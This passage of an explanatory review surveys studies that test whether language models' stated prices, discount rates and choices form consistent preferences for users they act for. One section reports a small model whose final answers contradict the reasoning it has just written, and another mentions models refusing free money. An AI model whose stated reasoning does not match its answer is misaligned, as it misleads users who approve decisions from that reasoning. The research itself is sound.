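The answers to two item queries therefore predict the answer to the offer-pair query. Suppose a model answers that a user would pay up to $200 for room A and up to $260 for room B, and the hotel charges $150 for A and $190 for B. Room A leaves her $50 better off and room B $70, so B should be better by $20. But when a tester asks about the two offers directly, the model answers −$10, meaning that B would have to be $10 cheaper to match A. The two results differ by $30, and an assistant that used the item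 values would book B, while one that used the direct answer would book A.

A gap of the same size can be harmless. If the direct answer had been $50, it would also have been $30 away from the prediction, but the assistant would have booked B either way.

### Checking a path and checking the whole set

The study uses two local checks. The first, called the item check here, compares a direct answer with the difference between two item values. The second, the path check, uses only offer-pair queries. The tester adds a third room, M, and asks about A against M and M against B. If the answers are $15 and −$5, the path from A to B adds up to $10. The direct answer was −$10, so the gap is $20. With one utility function there would be no gap, because M's value would cancel out of the sum.

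Passing a few local checks doesn't guarantee that all the answers fit together, so Ford and colleagues also fitted one set of item values to all the answers in a group. They chose the values that came closest to the answers overall and measured what was left over:

T = √[(1/Q) × Σ(Y_c − m_c)²]

Here Q is the number of questions, Y_c is the model's average answer to question c, and m_c is the answer that the fitted values imply. T is the typical error, in dollars, that remains after the best fit.

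For rooms A and B, the three answers are $200, $260 and −$10. In the best fit, the rooms are worth $210 and $250, which implies a direct answer of $0. Each of the three answers is then off by $10, so T is $10. This is smaller than the $30 gap because the fit spreads the disagreement over all three questions. The fitted values make the user indifferent between the two offers, although the answers to neither kind of question suggested this.

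Ford and colleagues give each item its own value, with no formula linking it to stars or floor area. A large T therefore can't come from choosing the wrong formula for what makes a room attractive. Jovine and colleagues did run into this problem with weights. In their headphones task, the user had a strict budget and a list of required features, which a weighted sum represents badly. When they removed these requirements from the description, the method with weights did much better.

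T will rarely be exactly zero, even for a consistent model, because the answers vary by chance. To estimate how large T would get by chance alone, the researchers drew 2,000 artificial sets of answers. These kept the scatter of the model's answers to each question but shifted the centre to the amount that the fitted values implied. The researchers calculated T for each set, and if fewer than 0.56% of the artificial values were as large as the real one, they concluded that no single utility function fitted. This cutoff keeps the chance of any false alarm across a model's nine groups below 5%.

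### Flights, apartments and hotels

Ford and colleagues wrote three short descriptions of a user for each of three domains (flights, apartments and hotels), giving nine groups of questions per model. One flight user wants low fares above all, another wants short trips and a third wants a balance. None of the descriptions contains an amount. The user who wants short trips, for example, is "willing to pay somewhat more for a shorter flight", and the model has to decide how much more.

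The groups contain 240 offer-pair queries and 60 item queries in total. The researchers put each question to each of six models 15 times, always in a fresh conversation, so a model never saw its earlier answers. The first three columns of figures below show T as a percentage of the average listed price. The others show how often the local checks failed and how often the item check reversed the choice:

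| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Path check failed | Item check failed | Choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
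| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Five models failed the overall test in all nine groups, and Qwen failed it in four. A local check counted as failed when the gap was too large to attribute to chance at the 95% level, so a perfectly consistent model would fail about 5% of these checks. Qwen failed the path check at close to that rate, but every model failed the item check far more often.

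Qwen's five passes are weak evidence that its answers to different questions agree. For the apartment user who cares most about rent, Qwen passed with a T of $67 a month, while Claude failed with a T of $28. Qwen passed because its answers varied so much from call to call that a $67 error could have been chance. Counting passes therefore rewards erratic answers, and comparing the size of the error is fairer. By that measure, Qwen was the worst of the six models for hotels.

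### Large errors and reversed choices

Relative to price, the errors for hotels were at least four times as large as those for the other domains. This is partly because of how the researchers built the groups. The fit has 19 free values to match 38 answers for flights, and 21 values to match 39 answers for apartments. For hotels it has only three values to match 23 answers, so it can absorb much less of any disagreement. But if the disagreements behaved like random noise, this difference would make T only about a third larger for hotels.

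The hotel rooms were also strange. Ford and colleagues described them only by rating (0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars) and combined every rating with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000. Some questions could therefore involve a half-star room for $1,000 a night, and a model has probably seen few examples of people considering such an offer. The hotel figures are weak evidence of how well a model would compare two ordinary rooms.

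Hotels had the largest errors but almost no reversals. Ford and colleagues counted a reversal only when the item values clearly favoured one offer and the direct answer clearly favoured the other. Across the six models, this happened in 19 of 288 comparisons, of which 12 involved flights, six apartments and one hotels. The hotel offers were probably so far apart in value that even a large error left the same one ahead. The flight offers were closer, so a modest error was enough to change which one came out ahead.

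The measure a designer uses can therefore change which model looks best. Claude had the smallest error for apartments but the most reversals overall, including five in its 18 flight comparisons. GPT-5.5 failed the item check for all 18 pairs of flights but reversed only one. An assistant that only picks the better of two flights could still work with GPT-5.5's inconsistent amounts, but one that bids for an upgrade would spend the wrong amount.

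None of these rates predicts how often an assistant would book the wrong flight, because the rates depend on which pairs the researchers chose. A set with more pairs of nearly equal options would produce more reversals.

### When small steps add up to too much

Software that compares many similar options may estimate a large difference by adding up small ones. To test whether this is safe, Ford and colleagues took four changes, two in the floor area of an apartment and two in the length of a flight. They divided each change into 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and compared the sum of the model's values for the steps with its direct answer for the whole change.

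All six models gave less consistent values over 16 steps than over two. As a share of the average price, the gap between values grew from 5.8% to 11.6% for GPT-5.5, from 5.7% to 17.1% for Claude and from 8.3% to 36.2% for GPT-OSS. The gap did not grow at every stage for every model, and four paths are too few to establish a general rule.

Rounding is one possible cause. If a slightly larger flat is worth $3 more a month but the model rounds the amount up to $5, 16 such steps add up to $80 instead of $48. A tester could look for this by asking for answers to the nearest cent, or by checking how many of the small answers are multiples of five. In some surveys about environmental improvements, the amounts that people would pay for the parts of a programme also do not add up to what they would pay for the whole.

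### Why more calls don't help

A designer might hope to remove the disagreement by asking each question many times and averaging. This works for random variation. But each answer in the study has two kinds of error, a random part that changes from call to call and a persistent part that stays the same every time the model gets that question. Averaging shrinks only the random part. If all answers vary equally, the expected value of T² is

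E[T²] = [(Q − k)/Q] × (σ²/n) + average of δ²

where k is the number of item values in the fit, σ is the standard deviation of a single answer, n is the number of calls per question and δ is a question's persistent error.

In the example of rooms A and B, if $200, $260 and −$10 are the averages the model would reach after endless calls, the persistent errors are $10 each and the second term is 100. If single answers have a standard deviation of $30, one call per question gives an expected T² of 300 + 100, or a typical T of $20. Fifteen calls per question reduce T to about $11, and 1,500 calls reduce it only to about $10.

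More calls also make it easier to detect a disagreement too small to matter. With enough calls, a tester could show that a model's answers about a $2,000 apartment are inconsistent by 50 cents. For this reason, Ford and colleagues report the errors both in dollars and as a share of the price.

The same limit applies to software that treats inconsistent answers as noise. LILO allows for random mistakes in the model's labels, which is sensible when the mistakes go in different directions. It can't correct a model that always misjudges the same kind of comparison in the same direction, because the fitted utility function will reproduce that mistake.

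### Reasonable users who would fail

Subtracting the price from the value assumes that a dollar matters equally to the user however much she has already spent. Economists call departures from this assumption wealth effects, and they can make a coherent person fail the item check.

Suppose a traveller has $1,000 left for the month. Room A is worth as much to her as having 25% more money left over, so she would pay at most $200 for it, since $800 plus 25% is $1,000. Room B is worth as much as having two-thirds more, so her limit for it is $400. The hotel charges $150 for A and $300 for B, which are $50 and $100 below her limits, so subtraction puts B's advantage at $50. But if she takes A, she has $850 left, and the money and room together are worth $1,062.50 to her. To be equally well off with B, she would need $637.50 left over, so B could cost $362.50, which is $62.50 above its listed price.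 The two estimates of B's advantage differ by $12.50, or about 6% of the average room price, even though both come from the same preferences.

That is as large as most of the errors for flights and apartments, but this traveller is an extreme case. For someone with more money to spend, the effect of a $300 room would be much smaller. Wealth effects seem more likely to matter in the hotel questions, where some rooms cost $1,000 a night. The descriptions don't give the user's income or savings, so a tester can't calculate how large the effect should be. The tester could easily find out whether the effect matters by adding a sentence saying that she is wealthy and that no price in the list would strain her budget.

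Another weakness of the item query is that the prompt does not state the user's alternative to buying the room. Ford and colleagues' measurement model assumes that the alternative is to buy nothing, so they interpret the answer as the most she would pay in that case. A language model might instead give the going rate, on the assumption that she could book another hotel. This effect would cancel in the subtraction if the assumed alternative were the same for both rooms, but it would remain if the model compared a five-star room with other luxury hotels and a half-star room with hostels.

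### The question or its wording

Ford and colleagues used one wording for each kind of question, so, as with the waiting-room prices, some of the gap between item values and direct answers may come from the wording. In a pilot, they compared five versions of the offer-pair prompt and chose one because its instructions about plus and minus signs were clear and it produced usable answers. They did not consider how consistent it made the models look. This avoids a biased choice of prompt, but we don't know how much the results would change with another one.

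Asking each kind of question in several wordings would show whether the wording or the kind of question causes the difference. If different wordings of each kind gave the same value, but the two kinds still gave different values, the kind of question would be responsible.

When language models grade written answers, the format of the reply can cause part of a disagreement. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The two methods conflicted for 23.3% of pairs, sometimes because the model gave both answers a 4 but preferred one in a direct comparison. The rate fell to 14.9% when the researchers used a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The remaining conflicts show that the coarse scale wasn't the only cause. Dollar amounts are already a fine scale, so the same remedy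 would probably help less with flights and hotels.

Asking for a single number can also hide uncertainty. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the values models endorse in general terms match their choices in specific situations more closely when the models may give a neutral answer to the general question. When they could also stay neutral in the specific situations, many did so almost every time, and the match disappeared. In the study by Ford and colleagues, a model had to give an amount even if it could not tell whether "somewhat more" meant $20 or $80. Asking for a range would show whether the answers to the two kinds of question conflict or are both guesses from the same wide range.

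### Are people any more consistent?

Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so their results can't show whether the models are less consistent than the users they would act for. Economists have studied a similar problem in people for decades, mostly with gambles. In a typical experiment, people choose between a likely moderate prize and an unlikely large one, then say how much each gamble is worth to them. Many choose the safer gamble but put a higher value on the riskier one.

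O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that such results do not always mean that preferences are unstable. Someone who slightly prefers the safer gamble might choose it 90% of the time but give it the higher value only 60% of the time, because stating a value is harder and her answers vary more. Under their strictest assumptions, they found clear departures from stable preferences in at most about 20% of 323 earlier experiments.

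People looked less consistent in the researchers' better data, which came from experiments where the same person both made choices and stated values. When the researchers matched each person's choices with their stated values and made specific assumptions about the noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 datasets. The errors had no common direction, since choices were more cautious than stated values in about half of the datasets and less cautious in the other half.

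The six models failed in 49 of their 54 groups, or 91%. This is close to the figure for people, but the two figures come from different tasks and tests, and neither measures how large the disagreements are. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even graduate students who compared high-quality written answers were often inconsistent. A fair comparison would ask people the flight and apartment questions and measure their errors in dollars too.

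A tester can ask a model the same question 15 times, without the model having access to its earlier replies, to separate random variation from persistent disagreement for each question. This is harder with a person, who would remember her first answer and might repeat it to seem consistent.

### Consistent answers that are wrong for the user

If a user's preferences fit one utility function of this kind, a model that fails the audit must have given at least one wrong answer about them. In the example with rooms A and B, the advantage of B can't be both $20 and −$10. The audit doesn't show which answer is wrong, and both may be, since the true advantage might be $80.

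A model could pass these tests and still be wrong about what the user wants. For example, a model might value every flight at $300, regardless of its length or who is travelling. When asked to compare a $220 flight with a $360 one, it would answer that the second would have to be $140 cheaper to be equally good. Every path adds up, every item check succeeds and T is zero. But the model would never pay a dollar to save the user an hour, even if she had written that short trips were her main priority.

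To test fidelity, Ford and colleagues suggest putting both kinds of question to the people who write the descriptions. The answers would show whether the item values or the direct comparisons are closer to what those people want. Until someone does this, a designer has no good reason to trust one kind of question over the other in general, though it is safer not to mix them. The choice of question can also affect predictions of behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that preferences estimated from standard economic questions did not consistently predict how models behaved in games about shared resources, but behaviour in one game did help to predict behaviour in another.

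## Money now, money later and years of life

Testers have to measure how much a user minds losing time separately from how much she minds getting money later. Sitting in a clinic's waiting room takes an hour out of her day. If an airline offers her a refund of €100 today or €110 in a year, choosing the later refund delays the money but takes none of her time. Someone who would want a lot of money for an hour in a waiting room may still be happy to wait a year for the larger refund.

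### From a switching point to a yearly rate

A discount rate is the yearly return that someone demands for receiving money later. At a rate of r, a payment of A that arrives in t years is worth

V = A / (1 + r)^t

today. A user with a rate of 10% would be indifferent between the airline's two offers, since 110 / 1.10 = 100.

Testers often find the discount rate with a list of choices. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of eight questions. Each question offers a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which shrinks from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. The model replies with the number of the question at which it first chooses the later payment.

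Suppose the model switches at question five. It chooses 17 cents in one week over 20 cents in four, but gives up 16 cents in one week to get the 20. The extra three weeks reduce the value of 20 cents to somewhere between 16 and 17 cents, say 16.5. This implies a required return of 20 / 16.5 − 1, or about 21%, every three weeks. Compounded over the roughly 17.3 three-week periods in a year, that return multiplies the money by about 28, which is a yearly rate of roughly 2,700%.

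These enormous rates come partly from the list itself. Even a model that switches at question two, the first question where waiting earns anything, could have a yearly rate of up to 143%, so the list can't distinguish a user who wants 5% a year from one who wants 100%. The list also covers only tiny sums, which people discount more steeply than large ones.

### Constant and present-biased discounting

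The formula above assumes a constant rate, so a month's delay costs the same percentage whether it starts today or next year. Many people are present-biased, which means that they mind a delay more when it starts now. A common formula for this is hyperbolic discounting:

V = A / (1 + kD)

where D is the delay in days and a higher k means less patience. With k at 0.01, $60 in 30 days is worth 60 / 1.3 = $46.15, so the user would rather have $50 today. If both payments move back by 365 days, the $50 is worth $10.75 and the $60 is worth $12.12, so she would rather wait for the $60. With a constant rate, the extra year would shrink both values by the same percentage and her choice would stay the same.

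A present-biased user might ask an assistant in January to hold out for the larger sum, then ask for the smaller one when it becomes available. Coherence alone can't determine which request the assistant should follow.

### Impatient models in 2023

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each model to answer as a survey participant paid in tokens, choosing between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger sum between one month and three years after that. Neither payment was immediate, so present bias should not have affected the results. The larger sums gave yearly returns of 5% to 200%, and the researchers asked the questions in 22 languages.

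GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time and GPT-4 16%. GPT-3.5 was no more likely to wait for a return of 200% than for one of 5%. When both payments came on the same date, it chose the larger one only 74% of the time, which violates dominance.

GPT-4's choices did depend on the return for waiting, so Goli and Singh could estimate its discount rate. For choices in English and in US dollars, the rate was 119% a year, compared with 4% to 30% in earlier studies of people. At 119%, $100 in a year is worth about $46 today, and at 30% it is worth $77. When asked to reason first, GPT-4 chose the later payment more often, 34.5% of the time, but it was still less patient than people.

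The human figures come from older studies that asked different questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The models are also long out of date, and some newer ones err in the opposite direction.

### Telling a model to favour the future

A user might tell her assistant to think long-term. Mazyaki and colleagues tested whether such an instruction works by adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. They turned each switching point into a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a payment keeps after the delay. In the worked example, the factor is 16.5 / 20, or about 0.83. A model's score was its average factor with the future-oriented prompt minus its average with the present-oriented one, and the highest possible score was 0.33.

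Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both reasoning models, came close to the maximum. When prompted to be future-oriented, GPT-4o instead discounted later payments more. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma 3 gave the same answer every time, while Llama 3.1 8B gave scattered answers to the same question.

A high score shows that a model follows the instruction, but the user may not want it followed that far. To get the maximum score, a present-oriented model must still take the early payment when it has shrunk to about 14 cents, which means turning down a 43% return for waiting three weeks. Few people would want that, even if they had asked their assistant to focus on the present.

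None of the models changed its answers when the location in the prompt changed between Iran, the United States and Europe in general. He and colleagues later found that the price newer models put on an hour's wait differed widely between countries. The newer models may be more sensitive to location, but the list could also have missed a difference, because everyone with a rate below 143% should switch at the same question. The model also gives only one number, so the list can't show whether it would switch back and forth if it were given the eight choices separately.

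### Patient on a questionnaire, impatient in a search

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave two small Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Each model answered as a 35-year-old with a stable job and as a long-term heroin user in treatment, both with and without written reasoning. The heroin user was modelled on the participants in a 1999 study, which also supplied the human figures for comparison.

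The researchers estimated k from the one-word answers. The last column applies the hyperbolic formula to show what each k implies:

| Respondent | k | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |
| Qwen3-4B, stable job | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | $89 |
| Qwen3-8B, stable job | 0.0016 | $95 |
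| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $95 |

All the models were far more patient than people. The heroin persona made both Qwen models less patient, as it should have, but they were still more patient than the people who did not use drugs.

For the Qwen models, the researchers then looked for the later sum at which each answer flipped. They kept today's sum and the delay fixed and repeatedly halved the range of possible later sums, which went up to 20 times today's. For Qwen3-4B with the stable job, the flip points gave an average k of 0.076, about 30 times the questionnaire's estimate. The median was 0.018, still seven times that estimate. The model therefore looks very patient on the questionnaire but impatient when measured by flip points, even though both methods use choices between the same kinds of payment.

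The search method may be partly responsible. Repeatedly halving the range works only if the model refuses every sum below some amount and accepts every sum above it. If its answers switch back and forth as the sum rises, the search closes in on just one of several points where the answer changes, and the resulting k is a poor measure of how the model discounts later money.

### When the reasoning favours one option and the answer names the other

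Qwen3-4B was less willing to wait when it reasoned before answering. Answering as the person with a stable job, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that the smaller sum "provides immediate access to the money". The search found a flip point for 26 of the 27 questions without reasoning and only 10 with it.

In some cases, the model's answer contradicted the reasoning it had just written. The published examples all come from Qwen3-4B answering as the heroin user. Offered $14 today or $280 in 19 days, it wrote that it would prefer the $14, explained why, and then answered "LATER". Offered $47 today or $924 in 160 days, it argued for taking the money today and chose that. When the later amount was $925, it made almost the same argument but chose to wait. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so randomness in sampling can't explain the change.

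Rios-Sialer and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but their other figures give some idea. For this model and persona, the search with reasoning found a flip point for only three of the 27 questions. The $925 answer is almost certainly one of the three, because it gives a k of

(925/47 − 1) / 160 = 0.117

which is the median they report for the three flip points. The $280 answer probably belongs to a second. If so, the model's apparent willingness to wait came mostly from answers that its own reasoning argued against. A user who read only the reasoning before approving such a decision would approve the wrong option.

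As the heroin user, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take the same amount today, and wrote that the delay might help with impulse control. On its face, this violates dominance, and the paper calls it irrational. Some people in treatment might want to keep cash out of reach for a while, but nothing in the prompt suggests that this user does.

There is no count of these cases either. However, with this persona and reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose the later payment on all but five of the 27 original questions, and the search found no flip point for 14. It must therefore have chosen to wait on at least nine of those 14. The search found no sum that changed its answer on these questions, so it may have waited for an identical sum several times.

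Both models are small, and the researchers did not run the search on a large one. These failures are a reason to be cautious about cheap assistants that run on a phone or laptop, but they are weak evidence about the most capable models of 2026.

### Investments with a deadline

The same paper tests 30 models, some of them much larger. Each had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most of the prompts also gave a time horizon. When it was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so the question had a correct answer.

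GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly all or nearly all of the time. Qwen3-4B chose correctly in only 24% of cases. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 50%, mainly because it picked whichever option came first. With a two-year horizon, swapping the order of the options reversed all of its answers.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models pass the test by applying a crude rule, "under ten years means short-term", without working out which payment arrives in time. The test can't show this because the larger payment always arrives after exactly ten years, so the crude rule and correct reasoning give the same answers at every horizon in the study. If the larger payment arrived after four years, the two would give different answers for horizons between four and ten years.

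Without a horizon, the choice depends on the discount rate, and some capable models chose based on the order of the options instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it more than 90% of the time in either position.

GPT-5.4 also chose the ten-year payment more often when it was larger, 62.5% of the time at $100,000 and every time at $300,000. Compared with taking $20,000 in six months, waiting for these sums returns about 18.5% and 33% a year, so GPT-5.4's discount rate here is probably somewhat below 18.5%. That is much lower than GPT-4's 119%, although the larger sums and the investment setting may explain part of the difference.

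### Higher incomes or longer lives

Some decisions, such as whether to take a well-paid but dangerous job, put years of life at stake. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared how GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans chose between whole lives. They started with 28 life stories of a few paragraphs each, covering work, family, friendships and the cause of death, then randomly varied details including income (by up to a third in either direction) and age at death (from 60 to 90).

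The analysis uses 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. Each person read two stories at a time and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 judged the same pairs but was prompted to choose as an American would, so the test measures the model's estimate of what people want rather than the choices it makes by default.

The researchers collected GPT-5.4's choices before they published the human results, so the model couldn't have copied those results from its training data. In Yan and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with drivers, the model could have repeated published figures, since the drivers' survey dates from 2001. GPT-5.4 may still have drawn on other studies of how people value longer lives, which its training data probably included.

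The table shows how closely the choices matched. The last two rows divide the weight on each attribute by the weight on income, as in the hotel study, and compare the result with the human one:

| | People | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a random person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Same choice when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Value of a longer life | – | 45% higher | 127% higher |
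| Value of avoiding hardship at work | – | 31% lower | 75% higher |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. People answered inconsistently, as if they chose at random about 30% of the time, and the other person might also have unusual tastes. A consistent respondent who usually sides with the majority will therefore predict better than a randomly chosen person. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference for 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first, with a margin of error that includes 100%.

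The match with average values was looser. With direct answers, neither gap in the last two rows was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable error. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting choices and worse at estimating how much income people would trade for a longer life. An assistant that overvalued longevity by 127% would turn down some dangerous but well-paid jobs that the average person would accept.

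After the researchers removed the estimated noise, about 80% of people preferred one life in a typical pair and 20% preferred the other. GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same answer each time, so its repeated answers did not reproduce this disagreement, though the researchers did not set out to test whether they could. An assistant that always sided with the majority would go against the preference of about one user in five.

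Giving GPT-5.4 personal details about each respondent did not make its choices noticeably more accurate. The researchers gave it the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk and long life. They suggest that the model may have had little chance to learn how preferences vary with personal characteristics, because many of the texts in its training data contain little or no information about who wrote them.

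## Testing choices against the axioms of rational choice

A tester can also check whether any fixed set of preferences could have produced all of an assistant's choices, which doesn't require estimating a price or a discount rate. Economists call this approach revealed preference, because a buyer who takes one thing when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first.

### Finding a contradiction in two purchases

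Suppose an assistant spends €10 a week on coffees and sandwiches for the user's train journeys. In the first week, a coffee costs €1 and a sandwich €2, and the assistant buys two coffees and four sandwiches. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and it buys four coffees and two sandwiches.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 coffees, 4 sandwiches | €10 (bought) | €8 |
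| 4 coffees, 2 sandwiches | €8 | €10 (bought) |

In the first week, the assistant could have bought the second basket and had €2 left for more snacks, so its choice implies that the first basket is better. Its choice in the second week implies the opposite. No utility function can rank each basket above the other, so if the user likes having more snacks, these purchases are inconsistent whatever her other tastes are.

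With more weeks, a contradiction can involve three or more baskets, as when the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out all such cycles. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a list of purchases obeys this axiom, some utility function explains them all.

An efficiency index measures how serious a contradiction is. The tester counts only a fraction e of each budget, so a purchase reveals that one basket is strictly better than another only if

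cost of the other basket < e × amount spent

In both weeks, the assistant spent €10 when the other basket cost €8. The contradiction therefore remains as long as 8 is less than 10e, which means e is above 0.8. It disappears at 0.8, so that is the index. Purchases without any contradiction score 1. A score of 0.8 fits a buyer who has steady tastes but may waste up to 20% of each budget.

Testers use many budgets because two make a weak test. Suppose an assistant chose at random how much of each budget to spend on each item, and could buy fractions of an item. It would contradict itself only if it bought more than 3⅓ sandwiches in the first week, out of a possible five, and more than 3⅓ coffees in the second. Each of these happens a third of the time, so both happen one time in nine, and random purchases would pass the test eight times out of nine.

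Even with many budgets, an assistant can get a perfect score by following a simple rule. If it always spent half the money on coffee and half on sandwiches, its choices would never contradict each other, so it would score 1 even when buying for a user who hates coffee.

### GPT's budget choices in 2023

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They had GPT-3.5 divide a series of budgets in four kinds of task: between risky investments, between earlier and later payments, between oneself and another person, and between foods. In all four, its choices scored higher for consistency than those of people who did the same tasks.

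GPT-3.5's consistency scores changed little with the temperature or with the age and gender in the prompt, but they did depend on how the researchers presented the choices, such as how the prompt stated the prices. The model is long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The result also doesn't show that the model weighed its options, since a fixed rule for splitting the money could have scored just as well.

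### Twelve models choose investments

Buchanan and Foster tested newer models on several rules at once. Twelve models, none of which reasoned before answering, chose between investments described by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary. The returns ranged from 2% to 18% and the standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Each model had to answer with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read each model's scores for the letters. For the five commercial ones, they mostly asked each question 20 to 50 times.

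Every model passed the monotonicity test perfectly by favouring an investment with a higher return and less risk. In the study by Cedro and colleagues, by contrast, models sometimes refused free money. The investment task may be easier because both options are ordinary and the model must take one, so it can't reject an offer for looking suspicious.

The other rules produced more varied scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

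| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
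| GPT-4o Mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

To test transitivity, the researchers checked whether a model that preferred investment A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Choosing at random would score about 0.5. Most models scored close to 1, but Claude 4.5 Haiku's preferences were circular in about one set of three investments out of seven. The paper's text gives the lowest score as 0.957, but Haiku's was lower. Some of Haiku's circular preferences may come from sampling, because 25 answers per question can give the wrong preference when two investments are nearly equal, but GPT-4o had a perfect score with the same number of answers.

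### When position decides

In the test with identical options, A and B are the same investment, so a model without a position bias would choose each letter half the time. A score of 0 means the model always chooses the same letter. Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias has no economic consequence in itself, since the user gets the same investment either way.

Position bias does matter when the options differ but are close in value. The researchers showed seven models each pair of investments in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. No model did so when one investment was better in every respect. Position determined 14% of the choices when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% when the model found the two investments about equally attractive.

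A model's score for identical options poorly predicts how often position decides its choices between higher return and lower risk. Gemma 4 scored 0.000, yet position decided only 4% of these choices, the fewest of any model. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, 0.836, and position decided 14%. Gemma 4 gives so much weight to risk and return that they usually outweigh its position bias, while Llama gives them little weight, so a small bias is often enough to decide the choice.

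The last column of the table has a similar weakness. Here the researchers added a third investment that was worse than both A and B, which should not affect the choice between those two. If it changes the logarithm of the odds of A against B by D, the score is

2 / (1 + e^|D|)

A decisive model can get a worse score for a change that matters little. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a D of about 2.7. An extra percentage point of expected return has an effect of about 1.5 on its choices, so the irrelevant option mattered as much as 1.8 points of return. For Llama 3.1 8B, D is about 0.16, but a point of return has an effect of 0.039, so the irrelevant option mattered as much as roughly 4 points. These conversions are rough because each score is an average over many questions, but they reverse the order of the best and worst models in the column.

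A seller could exploit this weakness by listing a decoy, such as a hotel room that is worse and more expensive than the one it wants to sell. Like a change of wording, the decoy would matter mainly when the assistant found two other rooms almost equally good.

### Does reasoning help?

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models that write out their reasoning with models that don't. They tested four axioms that together guarantee that a chooser can be described as maximizing expected utility:

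- Completeness requires a definite answer for every pair of options, which can include indifference.
- Transitivity rules out circles.
- Continuity requires that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence requires a preference between two gambles to survive when both are mixed with the same third gamble.

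In several model families, the reasoning models obeyed the axioms more consistently. Tak and colleagues conclude that using models without reasoning for economic decisions is "fundamentally ungrounded". That seems too strong given the near-perfect transitivity scores in the investment study, where no model reasoned.

Two of the four tests also leave little room for preferences. In the continuity test, the model chooses between a certain $20 and a gamble that pays $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. The prompt gives the goal as maximizing monetary gain, so the gamble is the correct choice once the chance of $30 exceeds 50%, because it then pays more on average. The independence test's prompt includes the same instruction. A model that reasons may do better on these tests because it calculates the average payoffs, which is useful but doesn't show that it has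 steadier values when nobody has told it what to maximize.

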